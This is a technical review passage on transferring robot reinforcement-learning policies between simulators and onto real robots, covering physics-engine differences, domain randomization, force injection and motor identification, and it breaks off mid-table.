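Hu and colleagues first trained a policy in the usual way, varying joint inertia, damping, motor strength, ground friction and payload, but with no static friction. The real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward. They then trained a model of the motors on recordings of the robot walking backward. With this model, the robot could walk forward on flat ground, though unsteadily, but couldn't climb stairs. When they instead added static friction to the varied settings, the resulting policy walked stably and climbed stairs.

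They don't give the number of trials, and they tested only one model of robot. But they had already varied most of the other obvious constants, which makes static friction a convincing explanation.

Testing a policy in a second simulator can't reveal an error that both simulators share. In Webots, the second simulator, the policy trained without static friction performed best, while the one that later succeeded on the real robot jittered and jumped, so the Webots results would have led to the wrong choice.

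Training with the full measured friction didn't work either, because the simulated robot stood still. Hu and colleagues think that friction cancelled most of the random movements a new policy needs to discover walking. Adding friction gradually to a trained policy produced severe jitter on the real robot. They succeeded by repeatedly drawing the friction from a wide range, between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so that some of the training was easy.

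In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) describe a similar conflict in large humanoids. By their estimate, a robot twice as big in every dimension needs joints 16 times as stiff to hold its position, but its motors deliver only 8 times the torque. Random joint targets early in training therefore push the motors to their limits, and the robot learns slowly. They first train a policy to perform the movement in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits, then train a second policy to imitate it in an accurate simulator.

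### How new constants change what a policy learns

A policy retrained under different constants can reach a similar score by behaving differently. For example, a hand holding a half-kilogram cup between two fingers has to press with at least 3.1 newtons per finger if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and 6.1 newtons if it is 0.4. If the reward penalises effort, a policy trained at 0.8 learns a light grip, which would drop the cup at 0.4. Retraining at 0.4 teaches a grip twice as strong, which might crush a paper cup. With even less friction, the best policy might be to carry the cup from below.

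Packer and colleagues saw such a change in Half Cheetah's gait. Policies trained with fixed constants ran with a fairly level body, while those trained on varied constants leaned forward and took short, stiff, twitching steps. This made them slower, but they could recover after a violent leap or a fall on their face. The researchers suggest that the new gait developed as a defence against settings such as unexpectedly strong motors. They observed the gaits in videos of a single run and didn't measure the difference.

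Gravity changes which gaits are possible. In a simple model of walking, the body swings in an arc over a straight leg, and gravity has to keep it on that arc. The *Froude number* compares the acceleration this requires with gravity:

    Fr = v² / (g·L)

Here v is the walking speed and L the leg length. At a Froude number above 1, the foot would leave the ground. At 1 m/s, the G1 has a Froude number of 0.13 on Earth and 0.79 on the Moon, so an ordinary walking speed on Earth is close to the limit on the Moon. The model is only a rough guide. According to figures that Casadesus Vila and colleagues cite, people start to run at a Froude number of about 0.5 on Earth but 1.39 in lunar gravity. They also cite an earlier project by Klein and Roberts, in which a G1 trained for lunar gravity walked mainly on its toes.

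Low gravity also makes jumping a practical way to travel. In *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Olsen and Alexis (2026) trained a four-legged robot for Martian gravity, and in simulation it jumped 3.1 m high and 3.9 m forward. With the same takeoff speed on Earth, it would rise only about 1.2 m. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to jump to chosen points in lunar gravity, so that a robot could cross gaps too wide to step over. A policy trained only to walk on Earth wouldn't find these routes, even if it stayed upright.

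Some of these changes come from the reward rather than directly from the physics. Most walking rewards subtract a penalty for motor torque. Holding up the body on the Moon takes a sixth of the torque it takes on Earth, so a penalty on the square of the torque shrinks to about 1/36 of its Earth value and hardly restrains the policy. *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments* (Arm, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) therefore scaled the reward with gravity and trained walking policies for gravities from the Moon's to twice the Earth's. On a real 15.65 kg robot in Earth's gravity, a policy trained this way used 23.4 watts at 0.4 m/s, 23% less than a baseline policy.

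Casadesus Vila and colleagues instead kept the energy and torque penalties the same at both gravities, but increased the penalty for hard landings sixfold for lunar training. Their Earth and Moon policies were therefore trained with different rewards as well as different gravity.

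## Do policies carry over between physics engines and game builds?

Moving a trained policy to another physics engine changes many simulator settings at once, including some that nobody chose on purpose. The results range from almost no loss of performance to immediate failure, sometimes for the same robot. In the most closely controlled comparison, letting a robot's limbs collide with each other reduced performance far more than changing how long the engine spent computing contact forces.

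Most of the tests below move a finished policy without further training.

### Why the same robot moves differently in two engines

A robot model usually comes as a file that lists the body parts, masses, joints and motors. The file rarely specifies everything, so each engine adds its own defaults and computes contacts in its own way.

Take friction. In the textbook law, the sideways force on a foot can reach μ·N in any direction, where N is the force that presses the foot down. MuJoCo normally uses a limit shaped like a pyramid, which is easier to compute:

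    textbook:  √(fx² + fy²) ≤ μ·N
    pyramid:   |fx| + |fy|  ≤ μ·N

Here fx and fy are the sideways forces along two axes on the floor. With μ = 0.8 and N = 100 newtons, both laws allow 80 newtons along either axis, but the pyramid allows only 57 newtons diagonally. A foot that pushes off diagonally can therefore slip in one engine and hold in another with the same μ.

Motors are another source of differences. The rotor, the spinning part of a motor, usually drives the joint through gears and turns much faster than the joint. With a gear ratio of G, it adds G² times its own inertia to the joint. A rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² behind a 10:1 gear adds 0.005 kg·m², which can be more than the inertia of a light lower leg. Many models leave this added inertia, which MuJoCo calls *armature*, at zero.

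Default damping matters in a similar way. A joint with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² and a damping of 0.1 N·m·s/rad loses 63% of its speed in half a second. If another engine sets the damping to zero, the same joint keeps swinging.

Collision shapes also differ between versions of a robot, because checking every part against every other part is slow and developers often leave most parts out. In *VMimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) timed several simulators on the Unitree G1 humanoid. One version of the robot for Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning software, had three box-shaped colliders. A version with 38 shapes that could also hit each other took twice as long to simulate with PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. Lu and Chen's own model checks 502 pairs of shapes.

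They also measured how quickly the engines diverge by putting the G1 in the same state in each one and advancing it by one decision, or 20 milliseconds. In Genesis, which follows many of MuJoCo's conventions, the resulting velocities typically differed from MuJoCo's by about 5%. In two programs that reimplement MuJoCo's physics for graphics processors, they differed by about one part in a million. A policy that keeps correcting itself may cope with a 5% error after a single decision.

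### Five tasks, seven algorithms and 100 random seeds

In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies in existing versions of five standard tasks and tested each policy for 100 episodes in every version of its task. For each combination of task, algorithm and engine, they trained 100 policies that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and other random draws.

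Four of the tasks existed in both MuJoCo and PyBullet, a Python interface to the Bullet engine. The table gives mean returns for three of them. TD3 is a successor to DDPG.

| Task and algorithm | PyBullet, stayed | PyBullet to MuJoCo | MuJoCo, stayed | MuJoCo to PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 153 | 2 | 199 | 130 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
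| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,488 | 112 | 1,762 | 401 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from and that nothing transfers from PyBullet. The pendulum results support this well. A TD3 policy trained in MuJoCo scored 112 in PyBullet, 61% of the score of a policy trained in PyBullet, while a policy moved from PyBullet to MuJoCo dropped the pole almost at once.

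The results on the other tasks are less convincing. TD3's policy kept about 60% of its MuJoCo score on PyBullet's Ant, which was counted as good transfer, but the two versions may not give the same reward for the same movement, and policies trained in PyBullet scored nearly six times as much there. Transfer from PyBullet to MuJoCo is also hard to interpret on Ant, because most of the numbers in the PyBullet observation are dummy variables. A policy trained on them has no experience of what those inputs mean in MuJoCo, so it could fail even if the physics were identical. In Half Cheetah, the mean returns were negative even in the training engine, so there was hardly any skill to transfer.

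CartPole had three versions: the hand-written equations from OpenAI's Gym library, Bullet, and an older engine called ODE. PPO scored between 193 and 195 when tested in the version it trained in. Policies trained in ODE scored 118 in Gym, and policies trained in Gym scored 76 in ODE. Every transfer into or out of Bullet scored 26 or less, which suggests that Bullet's version of the task differed more from the other two than they did from each other.

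Because the experiment used ready-made versions and didn't match their masses, timesteps or motor strengths, we can't tell how much of any loss came from the engines' methods. It does clearly show that a training score is a poor guide to transfer. The scores of PPO's CartPole policies trained in ODE had a standard deviation across seeds of 10 in ODE but 66 in Gym. In the pendulum task, over 95% of TD3's MuJoCo policies had a perfect score of 200 in MuJoCo, yet their scores in PyBullet ranged from about 75 to 200.

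With a spread of 66, the average of three seeds would typically be off by 38 points. Many transfer experiments use three seeds or fewer.

### Training in three simulators and testing in a fourth

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, tried harder to match the settings. Their software converts one description of the robot for each simulator, including the friction, motor gains, gravity and physics step. The remaining differences between simulators come mostly from the contact solvers and integrators. They trained a G1 to imitate 14 human movements and counted an attempt as a failure if the average position error of its body parts ever exceeded 0.5 metres.

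The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. Rows are training simulators and columns are test simulators.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32 | 23 | 50 |
| Isaac Sim | 14 | 96 | 60 | 4 |
| Genesis | 4 | 72 | 100 | 12 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are both NVIDIA simulators that use the PhysX engine, yet policies moved between them succeeded in only 14% and 32% of attempts. Policies from Isaac Gym did better in MuJoCo, which is a different engine, than in Isaac Sim. Whether two simulators use the same engine is therefore a weak guide to whether a policy will transfer between them.

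As a remedy, Lei and colleagues trained one policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. It succeeded in 56% of attempts in MuJoCo, where it had not been trained. They emphasise that this was 52.8 percentage points better than training in Isaac Sim alone, but it was only 6.4 points better than training in Isaac Gym alone. The percentages seem to be based on 140 attempts each, which would make the smaller gain 79 successes against 70, a difference that could easily be luck.

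The method also takes longer than training in a fast simulator, because each training round lasts until the slowest simulator finishes. A round took 5.0 seconds with all three simulators, compared with 2.1 seconds for Isaac Gym alone.

A smaller test compared the method with domain randomization inside a single simulator. On one movement, policies trained that way in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in both. The policy trained in all three simulators always succeeded. Lei and colleagues argue that randomizing friction or mass doesn't address every mismatch, because it leaves the contact solver and the integrator unchanged. The argument is good, but a test on one movement can't establish how much this matters.

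Training the policy in the simulators one after another raised success by only 3.5 points in an unseen Isaac Sim and 4.9 points in an unseen Genesis, and lowered it in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Adding a third simulator sometimes made the policy worse in the earlier ones, probably because later training overwrote what it had learned.

The paper includes a proof that mixing simulators reduces the gap to reality, but the proof assumes the main point: that some mixture is closer to the real world than any single simulator is. This isn't always true. Suppose two deterministic simulators predict a foot's next position with these errors:

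| Simulator | Error when landing | Error when sliding | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| B | 5 mm | 1 mm | 5 mm |
| Equal mixture | 3 mm | 3 mm | 3 mm |

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, under which the mixture's error in each situation is the average of A's and B's errors. Mixing helps here because A and B are wrong in different situations. If B's errors were 5 and 7 mm, the mixture's worst error would be 6 mm, and A alone would be better. Adding a simulator that shares the others' mistakes therefore shouldn't help.

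The researchers also trained policies on several combinations of simulators, with randomized parameters, and ran them on a real G1. All of them worked without further training. The test included no policy trained in a single simulator, so it doesn't show that combining simulators was necessary.

### Rotor inertia

Copying a physics constant exactly from one engine to another can make a policy fail. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to stand up and move on its hind legs. The policy learned the task in Isaac Gym, which sets rotor inertia to zero by default, but the same value made it fail in MuJoCo. With a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg·m², none of the reported MuJoCo runs failed, although the policy had never trained with that value.

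They don't explain the failure, but a likely cause is the controller that drives each joint toward its target. It usually applies a braking torque of d times the joint's speed. If the simulator holds this torque constant for a physics step h, and the joint has inertia I, one step multiplies the speed by

    1 − h·d / I

With h = 0.005 seconds, d = 0.5 and a light limb with I = 0.001, this factor is −1.5, so the joint reverses at every step and moves faster each time. Adding 0.005 of rotor inertia raises I to 0.006 and the factor to 0.58, and the joint slows down as it should. These numbers are illustrative. An engine that computes the braking torque implicitly would avoid the problem.

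The added inertia didn't remove every difference between the simulators. The robot followed forward and sideways commands about equally well in both, but its squared error in turning speed was roughly two to three times as large in MuJoCo, even when both used the same rotor inertia, so some other setting must have contributed.

### Self-collision, collision shapes and solver iterations

Lu and Chen's experiments come closest to separating the effects of the settings. They tested policies trained with InstantTrack, an open-source method that teaches the G1 to imitate recorded human movement. A policy's score is the share of the maximum reward it collects over 40 long recordings. If it falls, it gets no reward for the rest of that recording.

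The policies came from a simulator in which the robot's limbs could pass through each other. They scored 0.87 there and 0.75 in Lu and Chen's simulator. The two simulators differed in several ways, so the researchers changed the settings separately:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Turning on self-collision | 0.87 to 0.75 |
| Different collision shapes | about 0.02 |
| 10 or 100 solver iterations | none measurable |

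Turning on self-collision alone accounted for the whole drop. A policy trained without it can swing the robot's hand through its thigh without consequence. With self-collision on, the thigh stops the hand, and the impact can throw the robot off balance.

The drop was almost entirely a transfer problem. When Lu and Chen trained InstantTrack from scratch, it reached about 0.90 without self-collision and 0.89 with it. The two figures come from different scoring programs, but they are close enough that self-collision, which only requires the policy to learn to keep its limbs apart, is unlikely to make the task much harder.

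The result for solver iterations is less certain to apply to other engines. MuJoCo's solver here uses Newton's method, which often gets close to the solution in a few iterations, so going from 10 iterations to 100 may change very little. An engine with a slower method could still be far from the solution after 10.

Lu and Chen also moved their own policies between two of the programs that reimplement MuJoCo's physics, MuJoCo Warp and their own NablaEngine, which was written for this robot alone. Five policies trained in NablaEngine averaged 0.930 in both. Policies from early in training sometimes scored about 0.01 higher in the program they had trained in, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of training. A policy can therefore work equally well in a rewritten engine, provided the new code computes the same physics.

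### A grasp that transferred and a reward that didn't

Some tasks tolerate a change of physics engine much better than humanoid balance does. Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, trained a policy for a robot arm to pick up mugs by the handle. In Isaac Sim, with PhysX, the policy succeeded with 93% of upright mugs and 94% of inverted ones. In Newton, it succeeded in 85 to 90% of attempts, depending on the mug's position and the error in its estimated pose.

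Qiu and colleagues credit the policy's representation of the task, which shifts and rotates each image and movement so that the mug is always in the same place. They didn't test a policy without it in Newton, so this is a guess. The task probably helped too. The arm is on a fixed base, so it can't fall over. Its policy chooses small hand movements 12 times a second, a conventional controller carries them out, and the fingers touch the mug only near the end. A humanoid's feet, by contrast, hit the floor at every step, and one bad contact can end the episode.

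When someone retrains a policy in a different engine, the reward has to work there too. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, designed a reward that adjusts its penalties during training to make a humanoid move more smoothly. In one long MuJoCo run, joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than with an earlier method. In IsaacLab, with the same robot body and task, it was only 2.2% lower, which was within the noise. Making the smoothness term 50 to 60 times as strong didn't restore the gain.

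Fu and colleagues suspect that the physics step is the cause. To test this, they retrained in MuJoCo with a step of 1/60 of a second (the standard for this task is 0.003 seconds), and joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. A penalty on joint acceleration can therefore have a very different strength in two simulators, even with the same coefficient. The test may exaggerate the effect, because 1/60 of a second is also too long for MuJoCo's default contact stiffness.

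But there may not have been much of a gain to transfer. The 59.5% figure came from one run. When the researchers repeated the MuJoCo comparison from scratch with three seeds, joint acceleration was only 7.2% lower, a difference that could be chance. The improvement wasn't reliable even in MuJoCo, so its absence in IsaacLab shouldn't be blamed on the change of simulator.

Moving the reward to the smaller G1 revealed a plainer mistake. One term rewarded the robot for staying upright, defined as a body height of at least 1.1 metres. The G1 stands at 0.793 metres, so it could never earn this reward. Correcting the threshold and trying 38 combinations of settings still gave no significant gain in smoothness.

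### Rocket League

In the video game Rocket League, players use rocket-powered cars to hit a large ball into a goal. A commercial game like this is hard to run at high speed or in thousands of copies, so training in it is slow. For *On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Sim-to-sim Transfer*, Pleines, Ramthun and colleagues (2022) built an approximate copy of the game in Unity, a general-purpose game engine. They trained separate policies for goalkeeping and shooting in the copy, then ran them in the real game.

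The Unity copy of Rocket League imitated the game's cars and ball imperfectly. Unity's standard physics engine is PhysX, while Rocket League uses Bullet with many custom rules, such as an extra push on the ball when a car hits it. Even so, after the transfer to Rocket League, the goalkeeper saved close to 100% of shots and the striker scored on about 75% of its attempts.

The difference makes sense physically, because a goalkeeper can send the ball off course with almost any touch, while a striker has to send it in a particular direction. Small contact errors grow with distance, so a ball that leaves the car 5 degrees off is 3.5 metres off after travelling 40 metres. A striker can also miss in the simulator where it trained, so the 75% doesn't mean that transfer caused it to lose a quarter of its goals. A full match also involves cars bumping into each other and fighting for the ball, which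 these two skills don't cover.

Developers of Rocket League agents have since moved to RocketSim, a closer copy of the game's physics. It is also built on Bullet, omits the graphics, and runs much faster than the game. Like the game, it advances in 120 physics ticks per second of play, which avoids the error that a different physics step would add to every jump and bounce.

Training libraries such as RLGym add a frame skip, called *tick skip*. A common value is 8, so the policy makes 15 decisions a second and each action lasts 67 milliseconds. At its top speed of 23 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 metres in that time, more than its own length.

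The tick skip, like any other decision interval, should stay the same when the policy moves to the game. A new build of the game could also make the policy perform worse if it changed how the cars or the ball move.

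## Which training methods reduce dependence on simulator settings?

A developer can train a policy under many simulator settings, apply extra forces to the simulated robot during training, or measure the real robot and correct the simulator to match. No study compares all of these methods on one robot. Some of the strongest results on legged robots come from measuring the motors and then randomizing only conditions that vary in use, such as ground friction. Earlier sections cover the related methods of training against an adversary, training in several simulators, and giving the policy its own timing as an input.

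### Domain randomization

Ordinary training maximises J(π, c), the expected return of policy π in one configuration c. Domain randomization draws new settings for every training episode and maximises the average:

    find the policy π that maximises  E[ J(π, c) ],   with c drawn from ρ

Here ρ is the probability distribution the developer chose for the settings, and E is the average over ρ. The method relies on the real robot behaving at least roughly like some configuration within ρ.

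Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm with seven joints to push a puck to a target on a table. Training took place entirely in simulation, with 95 random settings. The main ones were:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
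| Gains of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Extra time per decision | 1 to 8 ms on average |

Most settings stayed the same for a whole episode. The decision interval was 40 milliseconds plus a new random amount at each decision, while the physics step stayed at 2 milliseconds. The simulator also added noise to every observation.

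The policy had an LSTM for memory. The researchers ran the policy on the real arm without further training, along with versions that lacked the memory or some of the randomization. An attempt succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target.

| Policy | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 25 of 28 |
| Memory, fixed link masses | 14 of 22 |
| Memory, fixed puck friction | 13 of 27 |
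| Memory, fixed decision interval | 5 of 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 3 of 12 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 8 of 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 0 of 10 |

Randomization made a large difference between the two policies without memory. The one trained without randomization succeeded about half the time in simulators with random settings but never on the real arm, so success across random simulators can overstate how well a policy will transfer.

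Leaving out the random extra time cut the success rate from 89% to 29%, even though it averaged at most 8 milliseconds on top of 40. Peng and colleagues conclude that the delay in the arm's controller was an important part of the mismatch.

They did little to match the simulator to the arm, and the two moved quite differently when given the same commands. The policy also succeeded in 91% of attempts when they stuck a packet of chips under the puck, which lowered its friction. But training required about 100 million decisions, or about 46 days of simulated time, which took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

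### What memory adds

Suppose a drone has drifted x centimetres from a mark, and its policy commands it to move back by a fraction f of that distance. The drone actually moves k times as far as commanded, where k is the strength of its motors. After one decision,

    new error = (1 − k·f) · x

If the policy can't observe k and has no memory, it has to use the same f for every drone. The best worst-case choice makes the weakest and strongest motors equally bad, which gives

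    f = 2 / (k_min + k_max)
    largest share of the error left = (k_max − k_min) / (k_max + k_min)

| Range of k in training | Best f | Error left, worst case | Error left if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.98 | 22% | 2% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.80 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.20 | 98% | 80% |

Domain randomization maximises the average instead of the worst case, so it would produce somewhat different fractions. A wider range still makes the policy more conservative, even on a drone with ordinary motors.

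A policy with memory can do much better. Say the motor strength k is 0.5 and the drone is 10 cm off. The policy commands 8 cm, but the drone moves only 4 cm. Dividing 4 by 8 gives k, so the policy can now command 12 cm to cover the remaining 6 cm exactly. Nobody has to program this division, because training rewards any use of past observations and actions that improves the next action.

On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of attempts and the policy without memory in 67%. The policy without memory had only 12 attempts, so the difference could be chance, though the policy with memory also did better in simulation (91% against 83%). A policy that received its last eight states and actions as ordinary inputs, without an LSTM, succeeded in 14 of 20 real attempts.

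Bao and colleagues describe another option, in which a *teacher* policy is trained with inputs that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact ground friction. A *student* policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensors. This makes learning easier, but the teacher's performance limits the student's.

### Random forces instead of random constants

Choosing 95 sensible ranges is a lot of work. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared domain randomization with a simpler method, *random force injection*, which keeps the physics constants fixed and adds random forces, averaging zero, to the robot and the objects at every timestep. These forces push the simulated arm off its usual path, so the policy learns to recover from states it would otherwise rarely visit.

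The tests used a real seven-jointed arm. It had to reach a point, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target without falling off. Each method had 21 attempts at reaching, 21 at pushing and 7 at sliding.

| Training method | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Falls in sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Domain randomization | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
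| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Domain randomization, with memory | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Random forces, with memory | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Random forces did clearly better than domain randomization at pushing. At reaching, the two methods differed by five successes, which could be luck. In the sliding task, domain randomization produced a cautious policy that kept the object on the plate but never got it to the target, while random forces produced a bolder one that dropped the object more than half the time.

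Domain randomization required 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, and took several days to tune, while random forces required 7 to 13 and took a few hours. Valassakis and colleagues limited themselves to two rounds of adjustment after training. Domain randomization might do better with more tuning, but they wanted to show how much work it requires.

Their pushing results look much worse than those of Peng and colleagues, partly because the test was stricter, requiring the block to end within 3 cm of its target.

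Memory made most of their policies worse, unlike in the earlier study. They suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds were too short for a policy to work out the settings, or that the networks needed more tuning. Short episodes can't be the whole explanation, since Peng and colleagues trained with episodes of about 4 seconds, though these contained slightly more decisions. Insufficient tuning seems more likely.

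They also tested a method that explicitly estimates the simulator's settings from recent motion and passes the estimates to the policy. Its estimates were off by 11 to 13% of their range, and it had no successes on the real arm, where the pushing policy was too dangerous to test fully. Estimation is difficult partly because different settings can produce the same motion. A heavy puck on a smooth table and a light one on a rough table can respond identically to a given push. A harder push would distinguish them, but the policy may not have tried one.

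### Disturbances that depend on the robot's state

Random forces that average to zero poorly imitate an error that always acts the same way, such as a stiff cable pulling a joint back whenever it bends. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) designed disturbances for errors like this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*.

Their starting point is that changing a physics constant has the same effect as adding a torque. Take a joint with inertia I, angular acceleration α and motor torque τ. If the true inertia is larger by ΔI, then

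    (I + ΔI)·α = τ     is the same as     I·α = τ − ΔI·α

Randomizing the inertia adds a torque equal to a random multiple of the acceleration, and randomizing the damping adds a torque equal to a random multiple of the speed. The simulator's equations determine the form of the torque that each randomized constant produces. If those equations leave out an effect that the real robot has, no choice of constants will reproduce it.

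The new method computes the extra torque with a small neural network whose input is the robot's current state. Nobody trains this network. The software draws its weights at random at the start of every episode:

```
for each episode:
    draw random weights for the disturbance network
    at each step:
        extra  = limit * disturbance_network(state)
        torque = torque_from_policy + extra
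        advance the simulator with this torque
```

Each network changes the simulated physics in a different but consistent way, which the policy has to handle for a whole episode. The extra torque could reach 50 newton-metres per joint, and a similar disturbance pushed the body with up to 80 newtons. Half of the 4,096 simulated robots had no disturbance, because the policy wouldn't learn a proper gait otherwise.

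Cha and colleagues trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg. They compared the method with domain randomization and with random forces. All three included random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. In one simulated test, they added a spring to every joint, which none of the policies had been trained with. The table gives the average forward speed in metres per second for a commanded speed of 0.8.

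| Test condition | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Strongest joint friction and damping | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three policies trained with domain randomization collapsed and the third made no progress. A spring pulls a joint back toward a fixed angle, with a torque that depends on how far the joint has bent. Training varied mass, inertia, damping, ground friction and motor strength, none of which has this effect. A random network can produce a similar effect. The springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so they reached the training limit of 50 newton-metres at a bend of about 11 degrees.

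The comparison probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because the domain randomization policies walked at only about half the commanded speed even under standard settings. The best method also lost more than half its speed with the springs.

On the real robot, all three methods followed commands about equally well on an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, while some trained with random forces and all trained with random networks got across. Training with random networks needs no data from the robot, but someone still has to decide how strong the disturbances should be.

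### Fitting the motors

System identification reduces the mismatch instead of preparing the policy for it. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, use a procedure that requires only about 20 seconds of data and the ordinary angle sensors in a robot's joints:

1. They hang the robot in the air and command its legs to swing, slowly at first and then faster.
2. They replay the same commands in 4,096 copies of the simulator, each with different motor settings.
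3. They compare the simulated and recorded joint angles, and a search program draws new settings around the ones that matched best.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the match stops improving, then train a policy in the fitted simulator.

The fit covers four numbers per joint (inertia, damping, friction and a constant error in the angle reading) and one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such numbers, and fitting them takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. The legs hang free because contact with the ground would add unknown forces and the body's much larger inertia would mask that of the motors.

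The test on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 53 kg, compared three simulators. A policy trained without a motor model couldn't walk forward reliably, and a crane had to catch the robot. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, the policy from the fitted simulator walked at about 0.85 m/s, and so did one trained with an *actuator network*, a neural network that learns the motors' behaviour from data. The original version of that network needed about four minutes of recordings with torque sensors, which many robots lack.

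None of these policies trained with random motor settings. But the researchers still varied the ground friction and terrain, pushed the simulated robot and added sensor noise, so the study doesn't show that randomization is unnecessary in general. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained with no randomization or noise stayed up about as often as the others in simulation, but it made the real bicycle vibrate strongly and fall at once.

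Bjelonic and colleagues also report that ANYmal used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in earlier work, and they attribute this partly to straighter knees. The earlier figure came from an older version of the robot running a different policy, so the accurate simulator may account for only part of the saving.

Fitted values can differ from the physical quantities they represent. On a single motor with no added load, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value. On one leg joint of a complete robot, it was about four times as large as expected, because it also absorbed errors in the modelled weight of the leg and the effects of the motor's own software. The fit is therefore valid only with the same motor software, and it should use the same simulation rate as the later training. It also becomes less accurate as parts heat up and wear.

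Hanging a robot in the air doesn't show how its motors behave near their limits. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted those limits for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. They trained a first policy with default values and recorded the real robot using it to follow several sequences of commands. They then searched for the eight numbers that made the simulated robot's behavior most similar to the recordings. Two were hip and knee friction, and six described how much torque the knee motors can produce at each speed.

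Miller and colleagues compared the overall distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and actions in the recordings. A moment-by-moment comparison would work poorly, because small errors add up and the simulated robot soon takes its steps at different times from the real one. The team measured the differences with the Wasserstein distance and *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the averages of two data sets after transforming them so that differences in the shape of their distributions also show up. These measures ignore order, so a simulated leg that passed through the right angles and speeds in the wrong sequence could still score well.

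After one round of fitting and retraining, Spot's top speed rose from 3.7 m/s to 5.2 m/s, compared with 1.6 m/s for its standard controller. The researchers also adjusted the reward slightly, so the fit may not account for the whole increase. The method also requires a first policy good enough to run safely on the robot.

Identification can correct only what the model includes, and both studies left out the power supply. In simulation ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s, but the real robot peaked near 3 m/s because its battery couldn't deliver more current. Spot's legs swung forward more slowly than in simulation for a similar reason.

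### When the equations are wrong

Sometimes no setting of a simulator's existing parameters matches the real robot. Many legged robots carry the knee motor at the hip and connect it to the lower leg with a rod, which keeps the leg light. Simulators handle simple chains of joints best, so developers often model such a leg as if the motor were at the knee. They then convert angles and torques between the model and the real leg, but Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* that this conversion misplaces the motor's inertia.

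In their robot, the knee motor's angle is the sum of the hip and knee angles, so the motor has to turn even when only the hip moves. If both motors have inertia J, their energy of motion is

    real leg:       ½·J·(hip speed)² + ½·J·(hip speed + knee speed)²
    simulated leg:  ½·J·(hip speed)² + ½·J·(knee speed)²

When the hip swings and the knee stays still, the real motors hold twice as much energy as the simulated ones, so the real leg is harder to swing. Moving one joint of the real leg also pushes on the other. The simulated motors lack this effect, which is called coupling.

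Hong and colleagues measured how the motors and the whole leg respond to vibrations at different frequencies, then added the missing inertia and damping to the simulator. The corrected inertia at the hip was 0.072 kg·m² instead of 0.041, and the term that couples the hip and knee was ten times as large as before. They trained policies in four versions of the simulator and had the real robot walk five circular laps with each policy. The table gives the average difference between simulated and real speed, as a percentage of the commanded speed.

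| Training simulator | Difference in speed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary leg model | 17.3% |
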